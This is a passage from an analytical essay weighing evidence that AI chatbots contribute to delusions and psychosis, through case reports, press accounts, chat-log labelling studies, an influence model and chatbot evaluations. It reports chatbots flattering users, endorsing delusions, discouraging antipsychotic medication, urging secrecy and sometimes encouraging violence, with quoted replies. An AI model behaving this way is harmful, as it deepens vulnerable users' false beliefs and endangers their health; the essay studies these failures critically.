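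The order of events is harder to establish. Ms. A had worked with language models but had never used a chatbot until she turned to GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call as a medical professional. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years before, and among more ordinary queries she tried to find out whether he had left an AI copy of himself for her to discover. She then spent another sleepless night using the chatbot and was in hospital several hours later. Her sleep loss therefore began before she used the chatbot. The first odd idea seems to have come from her, around the time she first used it, and could have been a grieving sister's hope or the start of a delusion.

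Later summaries make this order less clear. López González writes of "several sleepless days". *Lost in Delusion* (2026) puts the patient's return to stimulants before the first episode, but it came before the second. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) attributes the relapse to continued chatbot use after she stopped medication, and leaves out the stimulants and the second period of lost sleep. Anyone judging the case should work from the original report.

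The other possible causes are substantial. Ms. A was taking 40 mg a day of methylphenidate, a stimulant for ADHD, and 150 mg of venlafaxine, an antidepressant. She had barely slept and described a long-standing tendency towards "magical thinking". Pierre and colleagues do not say how long she had been on those doses, or whether she had worked similar sleepless shifts before without trouble. If she had, the chatbot was the main new factor that night, and the case against it would be considerably stronger.

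In her chat log, she and the chatbot both added material. She came up with the idea that her brother had left a digital self. She gave the chatbot details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was not possible. But it also produced a long list of his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

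This is good evidence for the output claim and some evidence for the belief claim. The chatbot gave her apparently factual reasons to think she could reach her brother, and her conviction grew that same night. But she went without sleep that night, so we can't tell from the log how much the replies contributed. She doesn't repeat any of the chatbot's additions in the published extracts, and we can't tell from them where she got the idea that ChatGPT was testing her. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot "clearly" played a facilitating or mediating role in forming the delusions, but "probably" would fit the evidence better.

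### Why her recovery and relapse don't isolate the chatbot

Ms. A's delusions cleared in hospital, and she went home after seven days. They returned three months later, and she spent another three days in hospital. The table shows what else changed over this period, which makes the sequence less clear-cut than a textbook case of withdrawal and re-exposure.

| Factor | First episode | First recovery | Relapse | Second recovery |
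|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Intense overnight use | Apparently interrupted | In use again | Planned to use it only for work |
| Sleep | Lost | Medication as needed | Lost during air travel | Not reported |
| Methylphenidate | Taking it | Withheld | Restarted | Not reported |
| Venlafaxine | Taking it | Tapered | Restarted | Not reported |
| Antipsychotic | None | Three tried in turn | Stopped | Restarted |

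All five factors changed together between the first episode and the relapse. Her recovery could be due to the antipsychotics, stopping the stimulant, sleep, the break from ChatGPT, or some combination of these, and the cause of the relapse is just as unclear. Isolating the chatbot's effect would have required her to stop and resume using it while her drugs and sleep stayed the same.

She lost sleep shortly before both episodes. She had gone back to ChatGPT, methylphenidate and venlafaxine at some point in the three months after discharge, but the delusions returned only after another period of limited sleep. This hints that sleep loss best explains when she relapsed, although the other factors may have made her more vulnerable to relapse.

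By then ChatGPT was also running on a different model, GPT-5, which Ms. A found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues report that the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Whether she was re-exposed to the suspected cause therefore depends on whether that cause is contact with a chatbot or a chatbot's endorsement of her delusion. She had the contact again but mostly not the endorsement, which shows that she could become psychotic without much of it. GPT-4o may still have contributed to the first episode, and the belief about her brother may have returned partly because the first conversation had developed it.

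A Naranjo score can easily hide these problems. The table gives scores for the chatbot and then for methylphenidate, with the recovery and relapse taken at face value and the hospital examination counted as objective evidence.

| Question | Chatbot | Methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | 0 | +1 |
| Did the illness follow exposure? | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after withdrawal? | +1 | +1 |
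| Did it return after re-exposure? | +2 | +2 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | −1 |
| Is there objective evidence of the illness? | +1 | +1 |
| Placebo, blood level, dose and earlier reactions (four questions) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

A score from 5 to 8 means "probable", so the scale rates both the chatbot and the stimulant as probable causes of the same illness, with the stimulant scoring slightly higher. If the assessor answers "don't know" to the questions about withdrawal and re-exposure because too much else changed, the scores fall to 2 and 3, which both mean "possible". According to *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, the scale also assesses only one drug at a time and ignores interactions. It therefore cannot account for the plausible possibility that a chatbot more easily influences a sleepless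 person on a stimulant.

The answer is clearer under the WHO-UMC categories. The chatbot's contribution to Ms. A's psychosis counts as "possible" because the timing is reasonable and other causes could explain the illness.

### Four other patients

Other case reports differ mainly in which alternative causes they do not rule out. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a man who believed that "unseen forces" were targeting him because of his work with AI. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who became manic after taking several drugs at a recreational event. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with fever, confusion and grandiose delusions. The table compares these cases with that of the Danish student, and its last column gives the WHO-UMC category that best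 fits the chatbot's role.

| Patient | What came first | Rival causes | Chat log | Course | Chatbot's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 (Caldwell and Ho) | Unclear | Cannabis, testosterone, growth hormone, little sleep, earlier drug-induced psychosis | No review reported | Left hospital the next day; no follow-up reported | Unassessable |
| Man in his 30s (Shah and Morrin) | Drugs, then symptoms alongside heavy chatbot use | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol, about five hours' sleep in six nights | Transcript of one long chat | Recovered over several weeks with treatment, no drugs and restricted chatbot access | Possible, as an aggravating factor |
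| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Chatbot use, by about three months | Likely viral illness, total insomnia, energy drinks, family history of mood disorder | Thousands of messages, found by her parents | Mania cleared in three weeks on medication; later depression and a bipolar diagnosis | Possible |
| Danish student, 20s | Probably heavy use, by about a month | Severe stress, a first manic episode with no outside trigger | Read in full by his psychiatrist | Improved in hospital while still using ChatGPT | Possible, and closest to probable |

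Caldwell and Ho think AI use probably made their patient worse because he worked longer and longer hours with it and lost sleep. That could be true even if every reply was harmless. Without a log, nobody can tell whether the AI endorsed his ideas or only supplied their theme.

Shah and Morrin had much better records. In their patient's transcript, ChatGPT gave replies such as "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It also gave some cautious advice, telling him, for example, to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. He doesn't ask for flattery in the transcript, though Shah and Morrin acknowledge that he could have done so in a separate chat they didn't see. They consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode.

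The evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment is better because it links a specific message to a specific act. The chatbot discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and he then refused the drug in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice. He might have refused for another reason, since many people with mania don't think they are ill. Later, at a second hospital, he refused olanzapine again and recovered without it, so the first refusal may not have changed the outcome much.

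The girl in Aquilina's case had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which could mean delirium. Doctors found no underlying physical disease, but Aquilina thinks the girl probably had a viral illness. The log began three months before she came to hospital and contained replies suggesting she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up talking to the chatbot for five hours at night. Her family history and later depressive episode suggest that she might have developed bipolar disorder anyway, in which case the chatbot could have brought on the first episode sooner or made it worse. The Naranjo scale also has not been confirmed as valid in children, so a score would mean even less for her than for Ms. A.

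The Danish student's case is the hardest for a sceptic to explain. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and took no drugs, and a smartwatch recorded about eight hours' sleep on most nights. Three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas, connected them to world events and urged him not to share them with people who wouldn't understand.

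His doctors agree with him that he would not have become ill without the chatbot, although they admit that nobody can know this. They are too confident, because first episodes of mania often occur in people in their twenties, and he was under heavy strain, with a thesis to finish and serious illness in his family. His relatives noticed that he was elated and sleeping less on a trip eight weeks before admission. That was about a month after the diary upload, but his doctors also say the intense use lasted eight weeks in total, which would mean it began at the same time as the symptoms.

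His recovery doesn't strengthen the case against ChatGPT either. His symptoms diminished in hospital even though he kept using ChatGPT and it kept confirming his delusions. He later admitted that he was still psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to get out, so he had faked some of that improvement. Three weeks later he had no delusions, although he never took the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. Medication therefore isn't needed to explain his recovery, but a break from the chatbot may not be needed either.

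Sarma says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors or underlying vulnerability, but that no one knows for sure. The Danish student's case is some evidence against this view, though not decisive, because a vulnerability can be invisible until the first episode.

### What press accounts can establish

Most public knowledge of AI-associated delusions comes from journalists, who can often confirm that a conversation took place and that someone acted on it. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, for instance, Micky Small describes going to a beach in April 2025 to meet a date who never came. But acting on a false belief doesn't make it a delusion, so a doctor would want to know whether she gave up the belief when nobody arrived.

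News reports usually leave out what a doctor needs for the first and third steps. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) covers 71 articles about 36 cases. Psychiatric history was unreported or unknown in 38 of the articles, and only four articles mentioned an alternative explanation. Of the 61 articles coded for evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents.

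Readers can overlook another possible cause of a delusion even in a detailed story. *Lost in Delusion* summarises a *New York Times* case that matches Eugene Torres's, and notes that the chatbot advised the man to take more ketamine, which can cause psychotic symptoms by itself. The summary also says that no earlier mental illness was reported, which is weaker evidence than a doctor asking and finding none.

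The press series by Morrin and colleagues has the same gaps because its 20 cases came from news coverage. It is useful for finding patterns to investigate, such as the drift from everyday tasks to fixation that Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes. But journalists may choose people who changed dramatically, and almost any heavy user will have started with everyday tasks. The series has no comparison group of people who followed the same path and stayed well.

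Adding more cases doesn't solve this problem. Abesadze and colleagues say their review analyzes 35 reported instances, but their table of "cases" includes opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 Chinese students and the review of 71 news articles. It also lists Ms. A and the patient Caldwell and Ho described. A reader who added the 35 to the individual case reports would count some people twice and some publications as patients.

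### Selection and hindsight in self-reports

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) did not rely on press reports alone, but analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Ninety-five came from the users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that delusions were present in 102 accounts and that the chatbot had validated beliefs in 50 of those. Everyone who wrote in was reporting harm, so these shares don't measure how common delusions or chatbot validation are among chatbot users in general.

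The two groups also described different things.

| Feature | Users' own accounts | Accounts by others |
|---|---|---|
| Previous psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Apparent first episode of a mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |

The form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the first two rows could easily mislead readers into thinking that relatives describe previously healthy people becoming ill for the first time. The other differences have several possible explanations. People who lack insight are less likely to report their own delusions, relatives may write in about more severe cases, and relatives can see someone withdraw without seeing what the chatbot wrote.

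The clinicians also found the accounts hard to interpret. Two of them rated each account separately, and they agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (kappa = 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on whether the account described a first episode of mental illness (kappa = 0.35).

Hindsight affects both self-reports and case reports. The Danish student mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but nobody followed it up. He came forward about six months after discharge, having read a newspaper article about Americans with AI-associated delusions. The article may have helped him recognise what had happened, or it may have given him a simple explanation for an illness with several causes. His chat log records what ChatGPT wrote, but he could still be wrong about how much it affected him.

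### Lawsuits and partial logs

Court cases affect which stories reach the public. Of the 45 news articles that the media review coded for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. The review suggests that litigation gives journalists a structured story, named parties and documents to quote, which favours coverage of extreme and especially fatal cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with a recorded outcome, so the coverage provides less evidence about delusions than its volume suggests.

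A legal complaint presents one side's allegations. It can show which messages the plaintiff relies on and what design fault they allege, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose those messages to support their case. Evidence from later stages can be much better, because a court may order the company to produce complete logs, and lawyers for both sides can question medical experts. If the parties settle first, there may be no finding.

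Even a judge's finding settles only the legal question. *Lost in Delusion* records that the judge in the Windsor Castle case found Jaswant Singh Chail psychotic but criminally accountable. Because the court examined the case, the finding is good evidence about his mental state, but it doesn't establish whether he would have gone to the castle without his Replika companion.

Newspapers and complaints usually quote only a few messages, which can leave out a lot. Readers of Ms. A's log would conclude that the chatbot had talked her into a delusion if they saw only "You're not crazy", but that it had tried to talk her out of one if they saw only its warning about a "full consciousness download". In either case, they wouldn't know that she had asked for "magical realism energy" or that she hadn't slept.

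## Reading chat logs to see who influenced whom

Newspapers and legal complaints quote chat logs selectively. A complete log avoids this problem, but it can be too long to read. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed 19 people's logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, and the largest contains 121,415 messages. Reading it at ten seconds per message would take more than eight working weeks. The researchers instead had a language model label every message in the 19 logs. A second study, by many of the same researchers, used some of those labels to estimate how much the user and the chatbot influenced each other.

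### From transcripts to labels

Many participants came through the Human Line Project support group, which had received about 350 cases by March 2026, according to Futurism. Others had already appeared in press stories about chatbots and delusions. All 19 logs came from cases of reported psychological harm, and the researchers had no official diagnoses. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o.

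When a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, ChatGPT stores the alternatives as branches. The researchers kept only one branch of each conversation. They also dropped hidden messages, such as system instructions, which can shape a reply although the user never sees them. The data can therefore include a chatbot's endorsement of an idea but omit an instruction that prompted it.

They then wrote definitions for 28 codes, based on the logs and on clinical questionnaires. Eight codes cover delusional content, eight cover self-harm and violence, six cover sycophancy, four cover the relationship between user and chatbot, and two cover the user's mental health. A message counts as delusional if it endorses something impossible or extremely implausible and seems to express genuine belief. The definition excludes fiction, jokes, common religious beliefs and astrology. It doesn't require the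 belief to be fixed, so a message may count as delusional even if the person who wrote it would drop the idea the next morning.

The language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, using the three previous messages as context. Scores at or above a cutoff, usually 7 or 9, counted as positive. The table gives the main rates, averaged across participants so that the three people who wrote or received 57% of the messages don't dominate.

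| What the message does | Written by | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shows any form of sycophancy | Chatbot | Over 70% |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% |
| Endorses a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% |
| Claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% |
| Claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | User | 20.6% |
| Shows delusional thinking | User | 15.5% |

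Chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did, which strongly supports the output claim for these conversations. But the ratio is weak evidence of who was leading, because chatbot replies are often longer than the messages they answer, so the annotator has more text in which to find a match.

The broadest figures are easy to misread. Sycophancy includes telling users that their ideas will change history, but also simple reassurance and restating what the user has said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages, so a patient teacher would score highly too. Moore and colleagues also report "signs of delusions" in more than 45% of all messages, about double the share that endorse a delusion. The broader category includes mystical talk of awakening or emergence, and messages that treat the chatbot as having feelings.

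The researchers also read samples of the logs and summarised what happened to each person. Nine of the 19 developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One user, relying on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. This is close to the uptake that co-construction requires, because the user built on the chatbot's error. Another user showed the chatbot articles and comments from acquaintances that contradicted its claims to be sentient, and the chatbot dismissed them.

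### How far to trust the labels

To check the labels, people rated 560 messages, 20 per code, with three raters per message. For each code, the language model had labelled ten messages positive, and the researchers picked the other ten at random. The raters agreed with each other moderately well (kappa = 0.61). The language model matched the majority of raters 77.9% of the time (kappa = 0.57).

These averages hide large differences between codes. The model of mutual influence uses only two of them, one for delusional messages by users and one for those by chatbots. Of the 20 messages that people checked for user delusions, the language model labelled 12 positive, and most raters agreed with eight of those labels. For chatbot delusions, most raters agreed with nine of 12 positive labels. With samples this small, the true share of correct positive labels for users could plausibly be from about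 40% to 85%. The human raters also disagreed with one another more often about user delusions (kappa = 0.53) than about most things they rated, so using a better language model to label the messages would not remove all the uncertainty.

The best-known finding from these logs is even less reliable. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated them in 33.3% of cases and discouraged violence in only 16.7%. These percentages are based on 82 user messages, and only two participants wrote five or more of them. Two researchers checked the users' violent messages by hand, but not the labels that a language model gave the chatbot's replies. In the validation sample, the model labelled ten messages as facilitating violence, and most raters agreed with the label for only three of them. Its labels may be more accurate for replies that come straight after a violent message,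 but the 33.3% is still a rough figure. Futurism quotes Moore as calling these exchanges "edge cases" that are nonetheless "obviously concerning". They show that chatbots sometimes failed badly, and even one such failure can matter a great deal.

### Why simple comparisons don't settle who led

Moore and colleagues also measured how often one behavior followed another. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages as it was on average across all the logs. Those logs include conversations about work or physics with no romance, so most of that ratio could come from the difference between romantic conversations and other ones, whoever started the romance.

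Moore and colleagues also found that the rest of a conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after a message with romantic interest from either side as after other messages. This largely reflects the fact that long conversations contain more romance, because the analysis compared messages at the same relative point in their conversations. Halfway through, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, while one of 20 has ten. The result has attracted attention because it suggests that chatbots keep people talking by flirting with them, but the researchers accept that romantic messages could either prolong a conversation or result from a user's heavy involvement in it.

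To get further, researchers need to compare each person with their own usual behaviour and take account of what both sides have just written.

### A model with four paths

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examines influence in chat logs using only the labels for whether each message endorses a delusion. It distinguishes four paths: the chatbot can influence the user (reinforcement), the user can influence the chatbot (mirroring), and each can influence its own later messages (entrenchment for the user, self-consistency for the chatbot).

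The model tracks an amount of influence for each path. Each time the speaker at the start of a path endorses a delusion, this amount rises by one unit. It then shrinks by a fixed share at every turn of the speaker at the end of the path. The remaining amount, multiplied by the strength of the path, is added to the log-odds that this speaker's next message will endorse a delusion. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.69 to them doubles the odds.

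For a message from the user, the equation is:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the store filled by the chatbot's delusional messages, z₂ is the store filled by the user's own, and β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the two paths. Each store changes from one turn to the next as follows:

z(now) = e^(−λ) × (z(previous turn) + u)

The new input, u, is the number of delusional messages that have arrived on that path since the previous turn, and λ sets how fast their influence fades. The influence halves every 0.69/λ turns, which is its half-life. The same equations describe the chatbot's messages, with their own baseline and paths. Baselines and strengths can differ between participants, and every store resets to zero at the start of each conversation.

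To test whether the influence ran both ways, Mehta and colleagues fitted the model again without the path from chatbot to user, so that the chatbot could echo the user's delusions but not affect them. The full model fitted the logs substantially better. The chatbot's messages therefore help predict which of the user's later messages will be delusional, even when we already know which of the user's earlier ones were.

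### How large the chatbot's effect on the user is

The user's effect on the chatbot has a strength of 5.68 and a half-life of 0.46 turns. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker, at 1.25, but has a longer half-life of 0.81 turns. The ratio of the two strengths, between four and five, overstates how much more influential users are. In the equation, influence fades once before it affects anything, and the user's fades faster. The next table shows how much a single delusional message adds to the other side's log-odds in the following turns.

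| Turn after the message | User's effect on chatbot | Chatbot's effect on user |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.26 | 0.53 |
| Second | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Third | 0.06 | 0.10 |

In the first reply, the user's effect is about 2.4 times the chatbot's. By the third turn the chatbot's is larger, but both are close to zero. Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot's influence on people as longer-lasting, but it is long only compared with the user's influence. A single delusional reply matters for two or three messages, and the influence lasts longer only when new delusional messages keep adding to it.

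The average user's baseline log-odds are −2.98, which means that about 4.8% of their messages would endorse a delusion if nothing delusional had come before in the conversation. One delusional reply from the chatbot adds 0.53 to the log-odds for the user's next message, raising the probability to about 7.9%. Without the first round of fading, the reply would add the full 1.25 and raise the probability to 15%. By the user's second message after the reply, the probability is back down to 6%.

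For every hundred delusional replies in such a conversation, the model predicts about three more delusional user messages in the next turn. The effect grows with repetition. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply, the effect would level off at about 0.92, and the probability of a delusional user message at about 11%. The user's own delusional messages would then raise that probability further through the entrenchment path.

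These figures describe an average participant, and some were probably much more responsive than others. They also measure only what people wrote. A user who becomes completely convinced of a delusion but asks only for help with a spreadsheet would produce no delusional messages.

### The chatbot's effect on itself

The strength of a path measures the effect of one message, but the total influence also depends on how many delusional messages there are. Mehta and colleagues therefore calculated how much each path added to the log-odds at every point in the real conversations.

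| Path | Average added log-odds (95% interval) | Messages with odds raised at least 1.65 times | Messages with odds raised at least 7.39 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.48) | 30.3% | 0.8% |
| User to chatbot | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.48) | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| User to self | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.63) | 28.3% | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to self | 1.09 (0.77 to 1.40) | 47.1% | 25.8% |

The chatbot's estimated average influence on the user is higher than the user's on the chatbot, although a single message from the user has more effect than one from the chatbot. This is partly because the chatbots wrote many more delusional messages. But the intervals for the two averages overlap so much that their order could easily be different in another 19 people.

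The chatbot's influence on itself was clearly the largest. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, its earlier endorsements had raised the odds of another endorsement more than sevenfold. This influence also lasted the longest. High influence at one chatbot message still predicted high influence 17 chatbot messages later, compared with nine messages for the chatbot's effect on users and four for the users' effect on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user sets it in motion.

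The result fits the way chatbots work, since their earlier replies stay in the context. The user's messages stay there too, so they may account for some of the effect. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of these logs to newer chatbots and found that a longer stretch of earlier conversation made GPT-5.4's replies more delusional, even after controlling for how often the chatbot had behaved that way before. Something in the conversation besides the chatbot's own endorsements must therefore have contributed.

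Because of self-consistency, an assessor should not count each endorsement as independent. If a log contains 40 replies agreeing that a user has discovered a new physics, most of them may follow from the first two or three. A chatbot can also keep a delusion going by sticking to what it wrote earlier, even if it isn't especially sycophantic. But a chatbot's influence on its own output is evidence only for the output claim. The belief claim depends on the chatbot's influence on the user, which is much weaker.

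### Why better prediction isn't proof of cause

Mehta and colleagues use an idea from the economist Clive Granger. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the past of both series predicts the second better than the second's past alone. The name is misleading, because a falling barometer helps predict rain but doesn't cause it. Mehta and colleagues say that they mean statistical dependence over time, and that something they did not measure could explain it.

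A worsening illness could also make delusional messages more frequent. The model can't separate this from the chatbot's influence, because it gives each person a single baseline for the whole log, and several of the logs span more than two years. If a man is well in January and manic in March, his baseline lies somewhere between the two, and the model can attribute the extra delusional messages in March only to influence along the four paths.

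The same thing can happen within a single day, without any change in illness. A user may have one conversation about a cosmic theory and another about dinner. Both the user and the chatbot write delusional messages only in the first, so the shared topic makes the chatbot's messages predictive of the user's. Giving each conversation its own baseline, and letting that baseline drift over time, would correct for much of this.

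Noisy labels can make the chatbot look more influential than it is. Random errors usually make a relationship look weaker, but the model also uses the labels to adjust for what the user already believed, and errors there can have the opposite effect. For example, the woman with the flickering street lamp might tell the chatbot only that the timing is "a bit odd". The annotator scores this 5 out of 10, which is below the cutoff. The chatbot replies that the lamp is sending a message, she agrees, and the annotator labels both messages delusional. In the data, the chatbot endorses the delusion first and she follows, although she may have been certain all along and too cautious to say so.

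The annotation procedure could add to this, because the language model reads the three previous messages before it labels a new one. This context helps it recognize that "Yes, exactly" is delusional after a claim about coded lamps but not after a remark about the weather. However, the label on a user's message then depends partly on what the chatbot has just written, which could account for some of the measured influence. Researchers could find out how much by having people label a sample of user messages without showing them the chatbot's replies.

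Other features of the method could hide a real effect. If a chatbot endorsed a delusion in every reply, its replies would all be classified the same way, so they couldn't help predict when the user's messages would become delusional, even if the constant agreement was doing great harm. The model also groups neutral replies with firm objections, since neither endorses a delusion. It therefore can't show whether users backed down when a chatbot disagreed with them, which would matter to a court considering a safer design.

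The logs also leave out most of what was happening in people's lives, such as when they slept, whether they took their medication and what their family told them. Interviews can fill some of these gaps. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Interviewees can also describe what they privately believed at the time, though only from memory.

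Despite these problems, the results are more informative than a collection of alarming quotations. They suggest that the chatbots in these conversations did more than echo what users had already said, and the size of the effect is believable for a single message. I would be much more doubtful if one reply had appeared to triple the rate of delusional messages. But an illness that changes over time, a shared topic and imperfect labels could each produce an effect of about this size, and we can't tell from the data how much of it would remain without them. Mehta and colleagues also warn against using their method to diagnose or screen individuals, and running it on one person's log would not show a doctor whether the chatbot had made that person ill.

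### What a comparison group would add

These logs all come from cases of reported harm. Someone who dismissed a chatbot's endorsement of a wild theory had no reason to send in a log, so the estimated effect on users is probably larger than it would be among chatbot users in general. Without logs from people who stayed well, nobody knows which of the reported rates are unusual.

Suppose researchers collected logs from 200 people who used GPT-4o just as heavily during the same months and did not develop delusions. If those logs also contained sycophancy in 70% of chatbot messages, sycophancy alone could not explain why some users came to harm and others didn't. If the figure were 40%, sycophancy would be a more plausible cause, although users with grand ideas may also invite more praise. Researchers could also use the logs to measure how often the annotator mistakes novelists, gamers and amateur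 physicists for people with delusions.

Running the four-path model on the same logs would help even more. People in any conversation tend to respond to what the other side has just written. If a strange claim from the chatbot raised the odds of a strange reply just as much in users who stayed well, the path from chatbot to user would look like an ordinary feature of conversation, and something else, such as lost sleep or an existing vulnerability, would be needed to explain the harm. If the effect appeared only in the harmed group, those users may have been more easily influenced, or their chatbots may have written more persuasively.

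The most useful comparison group would be users who raised an odd idea and later dropped it. Researchers could compare the chatbot's first few replies to these users with its first few replies to users who held on to their ideas. If the chatbot objected early to the first group and agreed with the second, that would be better evidence of its influence than any overall rate of flattery. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because users who are less convinced may phrase the idea more tentatively and so get a more sceptical reply.

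In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) attempted a matched comparison with simulated users. They based one set on 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and the other on 18,596 people from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. To match the sets, they grouped people by how much they posted, their writing style and the content of their posts. A language model imitated each person, using five of their posts as examples, and talked to a chatbot for 34 turns. A score for delusion-related language rose over the conversation in the first set and stayed level or fell in the second.

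The matching is a useful model for a study of real logs, but no human took part in these conversations. The score also came from a classifier trained to distinguish posts in the first set of forums from posts in the second. A rising score may therefore reflect little more than the imitation sounding increasingly like the first set, which includes forums about daydreaming or feeling detached from oneself rather than delusions.

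A study of real users would need to match the groups on hours of use, time of day, chatbot version, psychiatric history and conversation topic. It would have to recruit people without mentioning harm, because people with a grievance would otherwise be more likely to volunteer. It would also need to interview the comparison users, because it would otherwise count someone who never mentions a delusion in the chat as healthy.

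## Testing chatbots with simulated and replayed users

Testers can send the same messages to several chatbots and compare the replies. Chat logs from people who came to harm don't show how a different chatbot would have answered them. No patient has to take part in these tests, so testers can make the messages as delusional as they like. But the results depend heavily on the test's design. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first of eight models in one test but among the four worst of fifteen in another.

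### What a tester has to choose

The simplest test is to send a chatbot one message and grade its reply. Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, did this with 79 prompts that expressed psychotic symptoms and 79 ordinary prompts of similar length and style. The pairing makes the replies easy to compare, but a single message can't reveal whether a chatbot that responds well at first would go along with a delusion later in the conversation.

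A longer test needs someone to write the user's messages. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) used fixed scripts, so every chatbot received identical messages. But a scripted user can't react to the chatbot's replies. If the fifth reply would persuade a real user to call his sister, the scripted user's sixth message still continues as if the chatbot had never mentioned her.

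A second language model can play a user who reacts to the chatbot's replies. *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025) describes a public test called Spiral-Bench, in which a model plays a curious, overeager "seeker" who eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues borrowed this set-up in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) and found that the results can be unrealistic. One simulated user reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still typing, and ChatGPT-5 responded positively.

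Using real messages avoids this problem. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues replayed parts of the logs they had collected from harmed users. But those users were responding to a different chatbot, so the tested model has to continue a conversation that it might never have produced.

Most testers reach the model through the API, an interface for programmers, which leaves out parts of the consumer app such as the company's system prompt and filters. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 both ways, with research assistants copying messages into the app by hand. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in the app, though the difference was smaller, so testers can't apply one standard correction to API results to predict how the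 app would behave.

The last step is grading the replies. An AI grader can score thousands, but Reese, Zeneli and colleagues point out in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* that existing tests lack clinical validation. Human graders aren't necessarily better. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, two research assistants' scores correlated at only 0.41, and each agreed more with the AI grader than with the other. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) had coders practise on sample replies first, and the coders' agreement reached 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

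| Test | User's side | Length | Models | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Written prompts, with controls | One message | Three ChatGPT versions | Clinicians |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | 16 scripts | 12 turns | Eight | GPT-4o-mini |
| Sterna and colleagues | One script | 30 messages | Fifteen | Four psychology students |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Language model | 20 turns | Two, in the app and through the API | Research assistants and GPT-5 |
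| Nicholls and colleagues | Test messages after a role-played conversation | 0, 50 or 116 earlier turns | Five | Trained coders |
| Moore and colleagues | 589 real histories from 18 people | Up to 20 messages, with more for one model | Sixteen | GPT-5.1 |

### What single messages show

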